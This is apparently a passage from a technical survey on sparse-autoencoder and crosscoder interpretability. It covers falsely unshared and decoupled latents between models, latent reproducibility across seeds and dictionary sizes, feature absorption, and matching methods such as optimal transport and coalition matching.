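Two models can represent a concept in the same direction but use it on different inputs. After chat training, for example, a model may refuse requests that the base model would answer, even though both have a concept of refusal. A crosscoder latent fits such a concept poorly because it has only one firing pattern for both models.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this problem in a toy model, which they present as preliminary work. The two models shared all the planted concepts, and each concept had its own probability of co-activation. At a probability of one, a concept always appeared in both models at once, and at zero it appeared in each independently. Concepts with low probabilities came out as separate exclusive latents for each model, even though both models had them.

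The toy models were meant to explain a pattern in crosscoders for real base and fine-tuned models. These crosscoders had nearly equal numbers of latents exclusive to each model, and the interpretable exclusive latents responded to similar contexts in the two models. The basic toy model, in which each concept was either shared or exclusive, didn't reproduce this symmetry. The version with co-activation probabilities did, so differences in when the two models activate a shared concept are a plausible cause of at least part of the pattern.

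A fine-tuning experiment on Gemma-2-2B gives more direct but mixed evidence. A researcher trained two copies of the model to predict the last word of about 2,000 texts, half ending in "blue" and half in "green". One copy learned the correct words. The other learned the wrong color for half of the texts, which was meant to make the two concepts more correlated. A crosscoder trained on the two copies had an exclusive latent for each copy, and both latents promoted "blue" and "green". The cosine between their directions was 0.97.

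This looks like a shared concept with two exclusive labels, although in a comparison between the copy with swapped colors and the original model, only the copy had an exclusive latent of this kind. The nearest counterpart was a shared latent, with a cosine of 0.91. The experiment also used looser cutoffs, counting latents as exclusive below 0.3 or above 0.7. The concepts weren't planted, so nobody knows exactly what the fine-tuning changed.

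One proposed remedy is a tied crosscoder, which groups latents in threes that represent the same concept. One latent in each group fires for both models, one for only the first, and one for only the second. In effect, this builds the readable code from the decoupling example into the architecture. An extra weight makes the penalty lower for joint firing than for separate firing, since the plain L1 penalty would be the same for both. In a comparison of Gemma-2-2B with its chat version, one group responded to refusals, and its chat-only latent fired about a fifth as often as its shared one. A researcher can therefore see how much the two models differ in their use of a concept without labelling it shared or exclusive. The approach still needs to be tested on planted concepts.

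BatchTopK doesn't fully solve the timing problem. If the two models use a concept together on only 1% of its occurrences, adding a shared latent to two exclusive ones reduces the number of active latents by one on that 1%. A dictionary with limited room will do better using that latent for something else. The result looks like splitting because the two latents each cover some of the concept's cases, but they divide the cases by model rather than by narrower meaning. Such a concept is called falsely unshared here. The two latents may still be informative to a researcher who wants to know how chat training changed behavior.

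### Competition for latents

The errors so far make shared concepts look exclusive, but a shortage of latents has the opposite effect. A shared latent reduces the reconstruction error in both models, so under an L1 penalty its benefit and its penalty are both twice those of an exclusive latent, and so is its net benefit. When there are too few latents, the dictionary therefore tends to represent shared concepts first.

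Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested crosscoders on synthetic data in two settings. With 4,096 latents for 450 concepts (300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model), shared and exclusive latents fired about equally often. With only 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, including 100 exclusive to each model, exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones. In crosscoders for real models, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts.

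They conclude that an exclusive latent must combine several concepts to be worth including in the dictionary. This would be a form of merging, but not of a parent with its child, because the combined concepts need not be related. Frequent firing isn't enough to show that latents combine concepts. If an exclusive concept must be twice as common as a shared one to bring the same benefit, the exclusive concepts that get latents will be more common on average, even if each latent represents only one. The smaller crosscoder also had more latents than there were concepts, so it would have run short only if it used some of them for duplicates or fragments.

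BatchTopK has a similar bias. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. BatchTopK favours the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2. When they removed this bias by selecting the active latents separately for each model, the crosscoder produced more exclusive latents, but decoupling also increased. The number of latents that passed the latent-scaling tests didn't rise, so some bias towards sharing apparently protects against labelling shared concepts as exclusive.

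### Reserving latents for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* instead reserves some latents for each model. Before training, its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. The latents reserved for A take no input from model B and do not help reconstruct its activations, so their decoder length in B is exactly zero. This stops shared concepts from crowding out all the exclusive ones, but a reserved latent is labelled exclusive even if it learns a concept that both models share.

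The design's main test with known concepts uses 2,048 planted directions in 256 dimensions. Each model has 2.5% of these concepts to itself, 102 across both. Each active concept has a random strength between zero and one. Model B's directions are the originals after a random linear transformation and a shift, which changes the angles between concepts, so the second model is not just a rotated copy of the first. The team trained each crosscoder on 800 million pairs of activations and repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

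The dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did. It also outperformed a version of the remedy proposed by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, which requires a small set of latents to be shared and lets them fire more often. The advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than concepts, as is probably true of dictionaries for real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with reserved latents.

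The drawback was usually a higher rate of false positives. Some of the latents wrongly counted as exclusive had recovered a shared concept, and only these are falsely unshared concepts. The others matched no planted concept. A shared concept can end up in a reserved latent on each side, which is decoupling again. It can also end up in a reserved latent for model A while model B's share of it goes unreconstructed or is captured by other latents. Reserving too many latents makes such errors more likely. For example, a dictionary of 2,048 latents that reserved 5% for each model would have 102 reserved latents on each side for only 51 exclusive concepts.

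The planted concepts have no hierarchy. The generator gives them correlated firing probabilities, then switches each concept on or off separately. If it draws the probabilities once, the correlation affects only how common the concepts are. If it redraws them for each input, some concepts will tend to occur together. One concept doesn't imply another in either case, so none of the false positives can come from a parent-child pair.

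The scoring would also need to change before the test could measure absorption. A latent counts as recovering a concept if the cosine between their directions is above 0.8, so a parent latent that no longer fired on most cases of its concept could still pass. A child latent whose direction included the parent's at equal strength would fail, and might then count as matching no concept.

The team also used reserved latents to compare two real models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Latent scaling can't be applied directly between these two, so they fitted a linear map from each model's activations to the other's and used these maps to transfer latents. They then added a latent's original direction to one model's activations and the transferred direction to the other's, and asked a language model to rate how similar the effects were. A low rating counted as evidence that the latent was exclusive.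 The reserved latents scored as more exclusive than the most one-sided latents of an ordinary crosscoder.

However, a failed transfer is weak evidence that a concept is missing. One latent with the highest exclusivity score made Llama write about floating islands, while its transferred version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen probably does have a concept of a floating island, and it is more likely that the map transferred this direction incorrectly. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* therefore claims only that an exclusive latent marks a distinct representation, not that the other model lacks the concept.

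The comparison also produced latents resembling a parent and its children. With 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model, the latents reserved for Qwen included a broad one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and China's "debt trap" diplomacy. With 1% or 3% reserved, the broad latent remained, but some of the narrower ones were missing. When the team repeated the 5% run with two more random seeds, the broad latent appeared in all three runs and the narrower ones in two. The narrower concepts a researcher would report as exclusive to Qwen therefore depended on the number of reserved latents and the seed, even though the two models were the same.

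## Dictionaries of real language models, across seeds and sizes

The narrower latents reserved for Qwen appeared with some random seeds and not others, although the two models stayed the same. The cleanest way to measure such effects is to use only one model. If a researcher trains two dictionaries on the same activations, both have access to every concept behind those activations, so a latent without a partner is a product of the dictionaries.

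### The same-model baseline

Comparing two dictionaries for the same model gives a baseline for comparing dictionaries for different models. Suppose 40% of the latents in a dictionary for model A have no partner in a dictionary for model B. If 35% of the first dictionary's latents also have no partner in a second dictionary for model A, differences between the models are needed to explain at most a small part of the 40%.

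*Towards Universality* (2024) uses baselines of this kind. It compares dictionaries for Pythia and Mamba, two language models with different architectures, and sets the result beside two easier comparisons, one between dictionaries for two Pythia models trained from different seeds and one between two dictionaries for the same Pythia model. Ognev and colleagues' comparison of two seeds on one model serves the same purpose.

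A baseline from SAEs with different seeds is only useful if it uses the same dictionary sizes, text, similarity score and pairing rule as the comparison between models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average similarity of 0.376 between SAEs with different seeds (an SAE compared with itself scores 1). Pairing latents by decoder cosine instead of by correlated firing gave 0.92 on SVCCA, a score that compares whole sets of paired latents. The two figures may come from different experiments, so the pairing rule might not explain the entire gap. Still, a baseline of 0.92 would lead to very different conclusions about a second model than a baseline of 0.38.

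Even a well-matched baseline can underestimate errors that involve parents and children. Two runs of one recipe on the same activations will tend to absorb the same children, so their damaged parent latents will match each other. But two models may differ in how strongly they represent a child or how often it occurs, which can lead their dictionaries to learn different codes. False reports about parents could therefore exceed the baseline even if the models share all their concepts.

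### Two runs that differ only in their seed

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports the best-known measurement of how many latents two SAEs share. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. They used Hungarian matching to pair the latents by encoder direction and again by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with both cosines at least 0.7. By this rule, 42% were shared.

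They then trained seven more SAEs from other seeds. About 35% of the latents in each SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each other SAE, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would remain unmatched. So latents must differ a good deal in how often they reappear across seeds.

Many of the orphans have clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A researcher comparing two models could easily report such a latent as a concept that one model lacks. But here both SAEs describe the same model, and the second may cover these citations with a broader latent for legal references.

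The shared fraction was lower still, at 30%, for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. On Pythia, more latents or a higher L0 reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. Paulo and Belrose argue from these trends that absorption isn't the main cause of the disagreement, because absorption becomes more common at a low L0 and with longer training, and both made the SAEs agree more. They also found no absorption in their MLP dictionaries, though they note that the available measure was designed for the residual stream.

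The argument has a gap, because the amount of absorption in each dictionary doesn't determine how much the two disagree. If longer training makes both absorb the same children, absorption and agreement rise together. The matching rule would detect absorption that occurs in only one dictionary, if the effect is large enough. A fruit latent that stays off for apples reads the activation along $f - u$, which has a cosine of 0.71 with the faithful encoder direction $f$. If it also stays off for pears, the cosine falls to 0.58 and the two fruit latents no longer match. But if both dictionaries absorb apples and pears, the fruit latents match perfectly.

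### Which latents fail to recur

Gerasimov and colleagues measured reproducibility for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token, and changed only the initial weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder cosine with it was at least 0.7. The average latent recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs, but 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of them and 10% recurred in at most 5%.

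The type of SAE made a large difference. The table gives results for the same layer and dictionary size.

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Recur in at least 95% of runs | Recur in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK, trained for several values of $k$ at once | 64 | 0.88 | 72% | 2.8% |
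| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |

This helps to reconcile the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found with the 94% in the control experiment by Leask and colleagues, which used small dictionaries with an L1 penalty and the more lenient nearest-neighbour rule. No single figure describes how well dictionaries of the same model agree.

High agreement doesn't mean that the latents are right, either, because an L1 penalty can make every run converge to much the same distorted code. The L1 dictionaries are the most reproducible in the table, but Chanin and colleagues found absorption in L1 dictionaries for two other models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

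The latents that rarely recur tend to be narrow. On average they fire on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the reproducible ones. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write a short explanation of each latent. Among explanations that predicted the latent's firing reasonably well, 39% of those for rarely recurring latents contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for reproducible ones. Typical rarely recurring latents are for words beginning with "Tor", "Tro" or "wr". The reproducible latents more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings.

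Many of these latents look like children of spelling concepts. For example, "Tor" and "Tro" are both narrower cases of "starts with T". Different runs might split the same letter into different prefixes. Such splitting would make shared concepts look unshared, but nobody has shown that it explains these latents.

Latents that rarely recur across runs matter little to the model individually. Removing a given number of reproducible latents damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction more than removing four times as many rarely recurring ones. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the latents that recurred most often across runs, and after brief tuning it reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary one. A researcher comparing two models could therefore first discard the latents that don't recur within each model. This would remove many accidental orphans, but a parent that loses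 the same children in every run would remain.

### Different latents in the same space

A latent can fail to recur even if the new dictionary covers the same region of activation space with other latents. To test whether this happens, Gerasimov and colleagues compared the spaces that the latents span. The directions of the rarely recurring latents effectively occupied 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, while equal numbers of reproducible ones occupied about 80%. The main dimensions from one run also accounted for a second run's rarely recurring latents almost as well as the second run's own dimensions did.

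Much of that overlap could be due to the size of the space, which has roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. Even a random space of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of a random direction. Size alone is a less likely explanation for a second result. A classifier that learned to recognise rarely recurring latents by their directions in one run did nearly as well on another, with an F1 of about 0.7. These latents do seem to come from a common region that each run divides differently.

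A small planted model shows how this can happen. It has 100 concepts in 32 dimensions, 80 with ordinary directions and 20 confined to a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. The latents for the other 20 recurred in only about a quarter of runs, although the plane was more consistent across runs than expected by chance. Many different sets of latents fit about equally well when 20 directions share two dimensions.

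None of these planted concepts implies another, but a hierarchy would produce the same result. The faithful fruit dictionary and the one that absorbs both children span the same three dimensions, $f$, $u$ and $v$, even though their latents differ. A reproducible space could therefore come from dictionaries that split or absorb concepts differently, or from a crowded plane with no hierarchy. Gerasimov and colleagues claim only that crowding can cause instability, not that it explains every unstable latent.

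### What a larger dictionary adds

In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, changing the dictionary's size changes the latents more than changing the seed does. When they compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, only 57% of the larger dictionary's latents had a close counterpart in the smaller one, a much lower share than between two dictionaries of equal size. They call these 57% reconstruction latents and the other 43% novel latents.

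The names come from stitching, a test that adds latents to the smaller dictionary. Adding all the novel latents reduced the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. On text where the "make sure" latent fires, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger one's was 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary lacks concepts like this one, so changing the matching rule would not find them a partner.

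A short calculation suggests why the boundary lies near 0.7. Suppose a new latent fires at strength $h$ and has a cosine of $c$ with an existing latent, which already reconstructs the part they have in common. Before the insertion, the error is the missing part, $h^2(1-c^2)$. Afterwards the missing part is there, but the common part counts twice, which gives an error of $h^2c^2$. The insertion helps when

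$$c^2 < 1 - c^2, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c < \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.71$$

Leask and colleagues found a boundary closer to 0.4 for two dictionaries of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The lower figure could be due to new latents overlapping with several existing ones. Three existing latents at right angles to each other, each with a cosine of 0.4 to a new latent, would together account for about half of its squared length. The share of latents counted as "novel" therefore depends on a cutoff that has to be found separately for each model.

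An absorbing child falls between novel and reconstruction latents. Half of what the apple latent along $(f+u)/\sqrt2$ contributes is new and half repeats the parent, and its cosine of 0.71 with the fruit latent puts it almost exactly on the boundary. Stitching classifies the same kind of latent as novel if the parent is weaker than the child, and as a reconstruction latent if the parent is stronger.

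Swapping groups of matched latents from the larger dictionary into the smaller one almost always lowered L0, the number of latents active per token. We would expect this if larger dictionaries use splitting, absorption or composition to represent the same material with fewer active latents. Average L0 stayed between 35 and 44 as the GPT-2 dictionaries grew from 768 to 98,304 latents, so the added latents made the descriptions more specialised.

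O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar trend in dictionaries for embeddings of scientific abstracts. As the number of latents and L0 increased, latents became less similar to their nearest neighbours in a dictionary of another size. They also found many families in which a broad latent fires together with several narrower ones. But their search could find only parents that still fire alongside their children, so it would not place a fully absorbed parent in its own family.

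### Parent directions inside narrower latents

Leask and colleagues decomposed the larger dictionary's latents with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another dictionary's decoder directions instead of a model's activations. It represents each of 49,152 GPT-2 latents as a sum of about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". For example, a latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into science, famous people, German, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby includes sports, Ireland and words starting with "R".

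The meta-latents closely resemble the latents of a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2. Replacing each meta-latent with its nearest neighbour from such a dictionary made reconstruction only slightly worse. Narrow latents in a large dictionary therefore seem to contain directions that have their own latents in a small one. This would lower the narrow latents' decoder cosines with clean versions of the same concepts.

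The decomposition explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. In a test of whether it is meaningful, GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's components and chose the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. An "E" component in the Einstein latent does not prove absorption, because the meta-SAE uses only directions. The main "starts with E" latent might still fire on "Einstein", and checking this requires the activations.

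### First letters as known parents

The first letter of a word is the closest thing to a planted parent concept in a real model. Anyone can check whether a word starts with S, and each word that does is a child of the concept "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues used first letters to measure absorption in hundreds of SAEs. They prompted the model for a word's first letter, recorded its activations on the word, and trained a probe for each letter.

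To measure absorption, they first find the latents that best identify each letter, and count a letter as split if adding another latent to a small classifier raises its F1 by more than 0.03. They then collect the words that the probe assigns to the correct letter but that activate none of these main latents. For each of these words, they estimate how strongly each of the other latents affects the model's spelling answer. The word counts as absorbed if one latent clearly has the largest effect and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

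In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate was higher for dictionaries with 65,000 latents than for those with 16,000. Absorption and splitting both became more common as L0 fell. At low L0, the letter latents rarely fired on wrong words but missed many right ones, and at high L0 the reverse was true. The best compromise was an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0–12 and 50 to 100 in later layers, but no SAE performed as well as the probes.

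The original rate probably underestimates absorption because it doesn't count parent latents that still fire weakly or cases in which several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has moved the spelling information to a later word. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a newer version that measures partial and full absorption separately, and extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

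These rates come from comparing a dictionary with a probe, so they don't measure how often two dictionaries would fail to match. If we count only when latents fire, not how strongly, a latent with precision $P$ and recall $R$ has an activation similarity of $\sqrt{PR}$ with a perfect detector, which is never below its F1. The "starts with S" latent that misses "short" has an F1 of 0.81, so it would match a perfect detector easily. Two latents that each have an F1 of 0.81 are less certain to match each other, because their similarity could be as low as 0.53 if they miss different words.

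To test matching directly, a researcher could use the letter probes to identify each letter's main latents in a 16,000-latent and a 65,000-latent dictionary of the same layer, then match the dictionaries without using the letters. Every letter whose latents fail to pair would be a parent concept wrongly classed as unshared. Dictionaries trained from new seeds would suit this test better than Gemma Scope, whose developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had started every SAE from the same seed.

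### Splitting, rarity and poor training

Most orphans in a real dictionary have no label like a first letter, and several causes produce the same symptoms. Rarity is the hardest to separate from hierarchy, because a child can't be more common than its parent. When narrow, infrequent latents fail to recur, it may be because each run splits the parent differently or because rare concepts have little influence on training. A lack of examples alone seems unlikely to explain why the average unstable GPT-2 latent fails to recur, since at 0.18% of a billion training tokens it would have fired about 1.8 million times, but many unstable latents may be far rarer than the average.

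Insufficient training explains part of the instability. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of rarely recurring latents fell and then levelled off at about 8%. Longer training therefore doesn't remove the instability, but the remainder could still arise because each run ends in a different poor solution. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the share rose from 6% to 47% when the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, while in layer 4 of GPT-2 it fell from 22% to 9%. The large rise in Pythia may mean that training went wrong at the larger size.

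Before matching, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) excludes latents whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine of 0.1 or less. This removes latents that collapsed during training but keeps absorbed parents, since an encoder along $f-u$ and a decoder along $f$ have a cosine of 0.71. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes some of the instability to ordinary SAEs learning their encoders and decoders separately, and reduces it by tying each pair together. Such a constraint could also reduce absorption, as tied weights did in the toy models, so if agreement improved, it would be unclear whether the constraint had reduced absorption or the instability from separate learning.

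In a control with a randomly initialised GPT-2, which had learned nothing from text, the share of reproducible latents collapsed. The agreement between dictionaries of the trained model therefore isn't just an effect of the SAE recipe. Automatic explanations of the random model's latents could still score well, however, so a convincing label can't establish that an orphan represents a real concept.

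A researcher can test whether an orphan, such as the latent for countries in Supreme Court citations, fires on the same text as some combination of latents in the other dictionary. With 32,768 latents to choose from, a combination may fit by chance, so the researcher needs to test it on text that wasn't used to choose it.

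## Matching one latent to several, and the risk of false matches

If a dictionary has split a parent concept over several latents, or moved part of it into a child's latent, a matching rule must give the parent more than one partner to recover all of it. Optimal transport does this by dividing each latent's weight among partners in the other dictionary. Coalition matching looks for a small group of latents that together fire when the target does. Both work on the fruit example. But combining latents also makes it easier to find a false match for a concept the other model doesn't have.

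### Transport plans weighted by energy

Suvorikova and colleagues treat each dictionary as a quantity of material and ask how cheaply one can be moved onto the other. Each latent holds an amount proportional to its energy, $E[h_j^2]$, and the amounts in each dictionary add up to one. Call them $a_j$ in the first dictionary and $b_k$ in the second. Moving one unit from latent $j$ to latent $k$ costs

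$$c_{jk} = 2\,\bigl(1 - s_{\text{act}}(j,k)\bigr)$$

This is 0 if the two latents fire in fixed proportion and 2 if they never fire together. A plan is a table of amounts $P_{jk}$ in which row $j$ adds up to $a_j$ and column $k$ adds up to $b_k$. Of all such tables, the method chooses the one that minimises

$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk}\, P_{jk} + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, a \otimes b)$$

The first term is the total cost. The second is a regularisation term that moves the plan towards spreading every latent over all targets in proportion to their weights, regardless of similarity. The number $\varepsilon$ sets its strength. The transported fraction $P_{jk}/a_j$ is the share of latent $j$ that goes to latent $k$.

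Energy is a sensible weight because exact splitting and exact absorption both preserve the total. If one dictionary divides a latent into three pieces, the energies of the pieces add up to the energy of the whole. In the fruit example, the faithful fruit and apple latents have energies of 1 and 0.6, and their counterparts in the apple-absorbed dictionary have 0.4 and 1.2, so both pairs total 1.6. If every latent had the same weight, a parent would have too little weight to match all its pieces.

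The weights and costs don't depend on a shared coordinate system, so a researcher could apply the same method to two different models, although Suvorikova and colleagues don't do this.

### What the plan does with split and absorbed parents

Their result on splitting shows that when one latent in the first dictionary is split into several in the second, the plan sends each piece exactly its share of the parent's energy. Three equal pieces, for example, receive a third each. Together they account for the whole parent, even though each would fail a cutoff of 0.7 on its own.

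For absorption, let $\varphi$ be the share of the parent's energy that the child's latent has taken over. Without regularisation, the best plan leaves $1-\varphi$ of the parent with its reduced counterpart and sends $\varphi$ to the absorbing latent. The child goes entirely to the absorbing latent. With 60% of fruit inputs being apples, $\varphi$ is 0.6. Leaving out the pear latents, the plan is:

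| Faithful dictionary | Reduced fruit latent | Absorbing apple latent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Apple | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Fruit has 0.625 of the weight, and the absorbing latent receives 60% of that, or 0.375. It receives the same amount from apple, so it counts towards both concepts. This avoids having to assign the latent to one concept and leave the other without a partner.

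Once the totals are fixed, the only possible change is to move some amount $t$ of apple to the reduced fruit latent and the same amount of fruit the other way. That adds $1.72\,t$ to the cost, mainly because the reduced fruit latent never fires on apples, so the best $t$ is zero. Adding the pear latents doesn't change how fruit and apple are divided. In the match against the dictionary that absorbs both children, 20% of fruit goes to the bowls-only latent, 60% to apple and 20% to pear.

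Suvorikova and colleagues also define the fraction of a latent that goes to partners at or above a similarity cutoff. For the faithful fruit latent, this fraction is 60% with a cutoff of 0.7, all of it going to the apple latent, and 100% with a cutoff of 0.6. The measure gives a fraction rather than a yes or no, but the cutoff can bring back the original problem because the result still depends on the value the researcher chooses.

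### How far these results reach

Both results cover small, isolated groups of latents. In the splitting result, the group has only one source, so everything in the targets must come from it whatever the costs are. If the pieces of "fruit" were replaced with latents for tractors, those latents would receive the same fractions, although the cost would be 2. The result therefore explains how to interpret the fractions, but it doesn't show that a plan would pick out the right pieces from thousands of candidates.

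When full dictionaries are matched, all latents share one pool of weight. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that if two corresponding groups have different total weights, the difference must be matched outside those groups. Suppose weight is measured by energy, and the fruit family holds 30% of it in one dictionary and 20% in the other. Then at least 10% of the total weight, a third of the larger fruit family, must move from fruit latents to unrelated ones. Two models that represent fruit at different strengths could easily produce such a gap.

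Regularisation can also look like splitting. When a dictionary is compared with itself, each latent should ideally put all its weight on itself. The table gives the share of weight that stayed on the same latent for four models, two of them small and trained on simple children's stories.

| Model and number of latents | Sent to itself at $\varepsilon = 0.10$ | Sent to itself at $\varepsilon = 0.30$ |
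|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M, 64 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| TinyStories-33M, 3,072 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 Small, 3,072 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Pythia-160M, 3,072 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

In Pythia, even the weaker setting puts 71% of the weight on the wrong latents in a comparison where the right answer is known, so finding a parent spread over ten partners there would be very little evidence about the parent. In TinyStories-1M, the effective number of partners per latent across seeds, calculated from the entropy of each row, rose from 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ to 24 at $\varepsilon = 0.30$ for the same dictionaries.

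A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the spreading but makes the plan more sensitive to errors in the similarities. If every cost is within $\delta$ of its true value, the entries of the plan can change by at most $2\delta/\varepsilon$ in total. For $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is 0.2 at $\varepsilon = 0.10$ and 0.67 at $\varepsilon = 0.03$. Reporting the self-comparison beside the real one takes little extra work and shows how much of the spread comes from the method.

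The absorption result also depends on measuring similarity by activation. Suvorikova and colleagues give a counterexample with causal similarity, which compares how each latent changes the model's output. It requires a parent twice as strong as its child, whereas both have strength one in the fruit example. Suppose the fruit direction raises some output and the apple direction lowers it by the same amount per unit. The clean apple latent then lowers the output, but the absorbing latent, along $2f + u$, raises it, so their causal similarity is −1, the lowest possible score. If apples are still 60% of fruit, the optimal transport plan sends the whole apple latent to the reduced fruit latent, which never fires on an apple, and sends 75% of the fruit latent to the absorbing latent instead of 60%. The transported fraction therefore no longer measures absorption, even though the two dictionaries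 still reconstruct the same activations.

### What the transport experiments compared

Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs with 3,072 latents and five with 6,144 on each of the three larger models, but they compared each SAE only with others of the same width, although splitting should matter most between SAEs of different widths. Their only comparison between dictionaries of different sizes was a synthetic example with three latents on one side and four on the other, which they used to check their confidence intervals.

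One pair of latents from TinyStories-1M resembles a narrow concept inside a broader one. Both latents respond to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the plan sent 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. A one-to-one rule would give the pair a single similarity score and lose this asymmetry. But nobody planted these concepts, so the fractions aren't enough to confirm that one is the other's parent.

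The transported fraction of a parent also depends on the text sample. Suvorikova and colleagues used the same trained SAEs to test whether fractions differed between stories about families and stories about animals. In TinyStories-1M, 91 of 120 fractions differed after a correction for multiple tests. In the larger models, between 55 and 73 of 120 did.

Many latents can disagree even when the total cost is low. In the larger models, the latents with the lowest energy held about 10% of the energy but accounted for 28–40% of the cost, while the group with the highest energy held about half of the energy and accounted for 16–29% of the cost. That high-energy group had at most 16 latents, many of which responded to punctuation and common function words. A rare concept that exists in only one model could therefore go unnoticed in the total, and a researcher would have to look at the cost of individual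 latents to find it.

### Coalitions of latents

Unlike transport, coalition matching puts each latent either entirely in the group or entirely out of it. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use it to match latents to concepts that people have labelled in images. Their method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, records only whether a latent fires, not how strongly.

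The algorithm starts with all the inputs on which the concept is present. It picks the latent that best detects them, removes the inputs that this latent covers, and looks for the latent that best detects the rest. It stops when another latent would no longer improve the F1 score of the whole group, or when the group reaches a maximum size. To pick each latent, it uses a version of F1 that can give precision more weight than recall:

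$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

The recommended value is $\beta = 0.5$. A latent that covers only one piece of a split concept has low recall. Adding latents for the other pieces can make up for that, but it can't remove false positives.

A search for "fruit" in the apple-absorbed dictionary first picks the apple latent, which covers 60% of the fruit cases with no false positives. The reduced fruit latent covers the remaining 40%, so the two latents together give a perfect F1. A separate search for "apple" can use the apple latent again. In the dictionary that absorbs both children, matching "fruit" takes all three latents.

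The reverse search works less well, as it did for weighted sums. For the reduced fruit latent, the algorithm picks the faithful pear latent and stops at an F1 of 0.67. A researcher should therefore search in both directions and expect different results.

Klotz and colleagues tested the method on four types of SAE, with between 128 and 4,096 latents, trained on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. The concepts were 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped breast, and 80 kinds of everyday object. Coalitions of up to three latents consistently scored higher than single latents for all four types. (Their "one-to-one" baseline lets two concepts share a latent, so it is nearest-neighbour matching in the sense used here.)

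Part of that gain is automatic. With $\beta = 1$, the algorithm starts with the same latent as the baseline and adds another only if F1 rises, so the raw score can't be lower than the baseline's. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score that an untrained SAE gets from the same procedure, and coalitions still do better. The score also depends on how the group is built. For a Matryoshka SAE and a group size of ten, taking the ten individually best latents gave adjusted scores of 0.08 with 256 latents and 0.16 with 2,048, while the step-by-step search gave 0.34 and 0.40. This comparison doesn't measure the gain over single latents.

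To compare two dictionaries, even from different models, a researcher could replace the human label with the firing pattern of a latent from the other dictionary. But a human label has a meaning that doesn't depend on either dictionary, while a latent may itself be a fragment of a concept or a mixture of several. The published gain therefore shows that labelled concepts often need several latents. It doesn't measure how many parent concepts the method would recover that had been wrongly counted as unshared.

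### How a missing concept finds a match

A dictionary of 32,768 latents contains almost six trillion possible groups of three. Some will fit a given firing pattern by accident, especially if the concept is rare and the sample is small.

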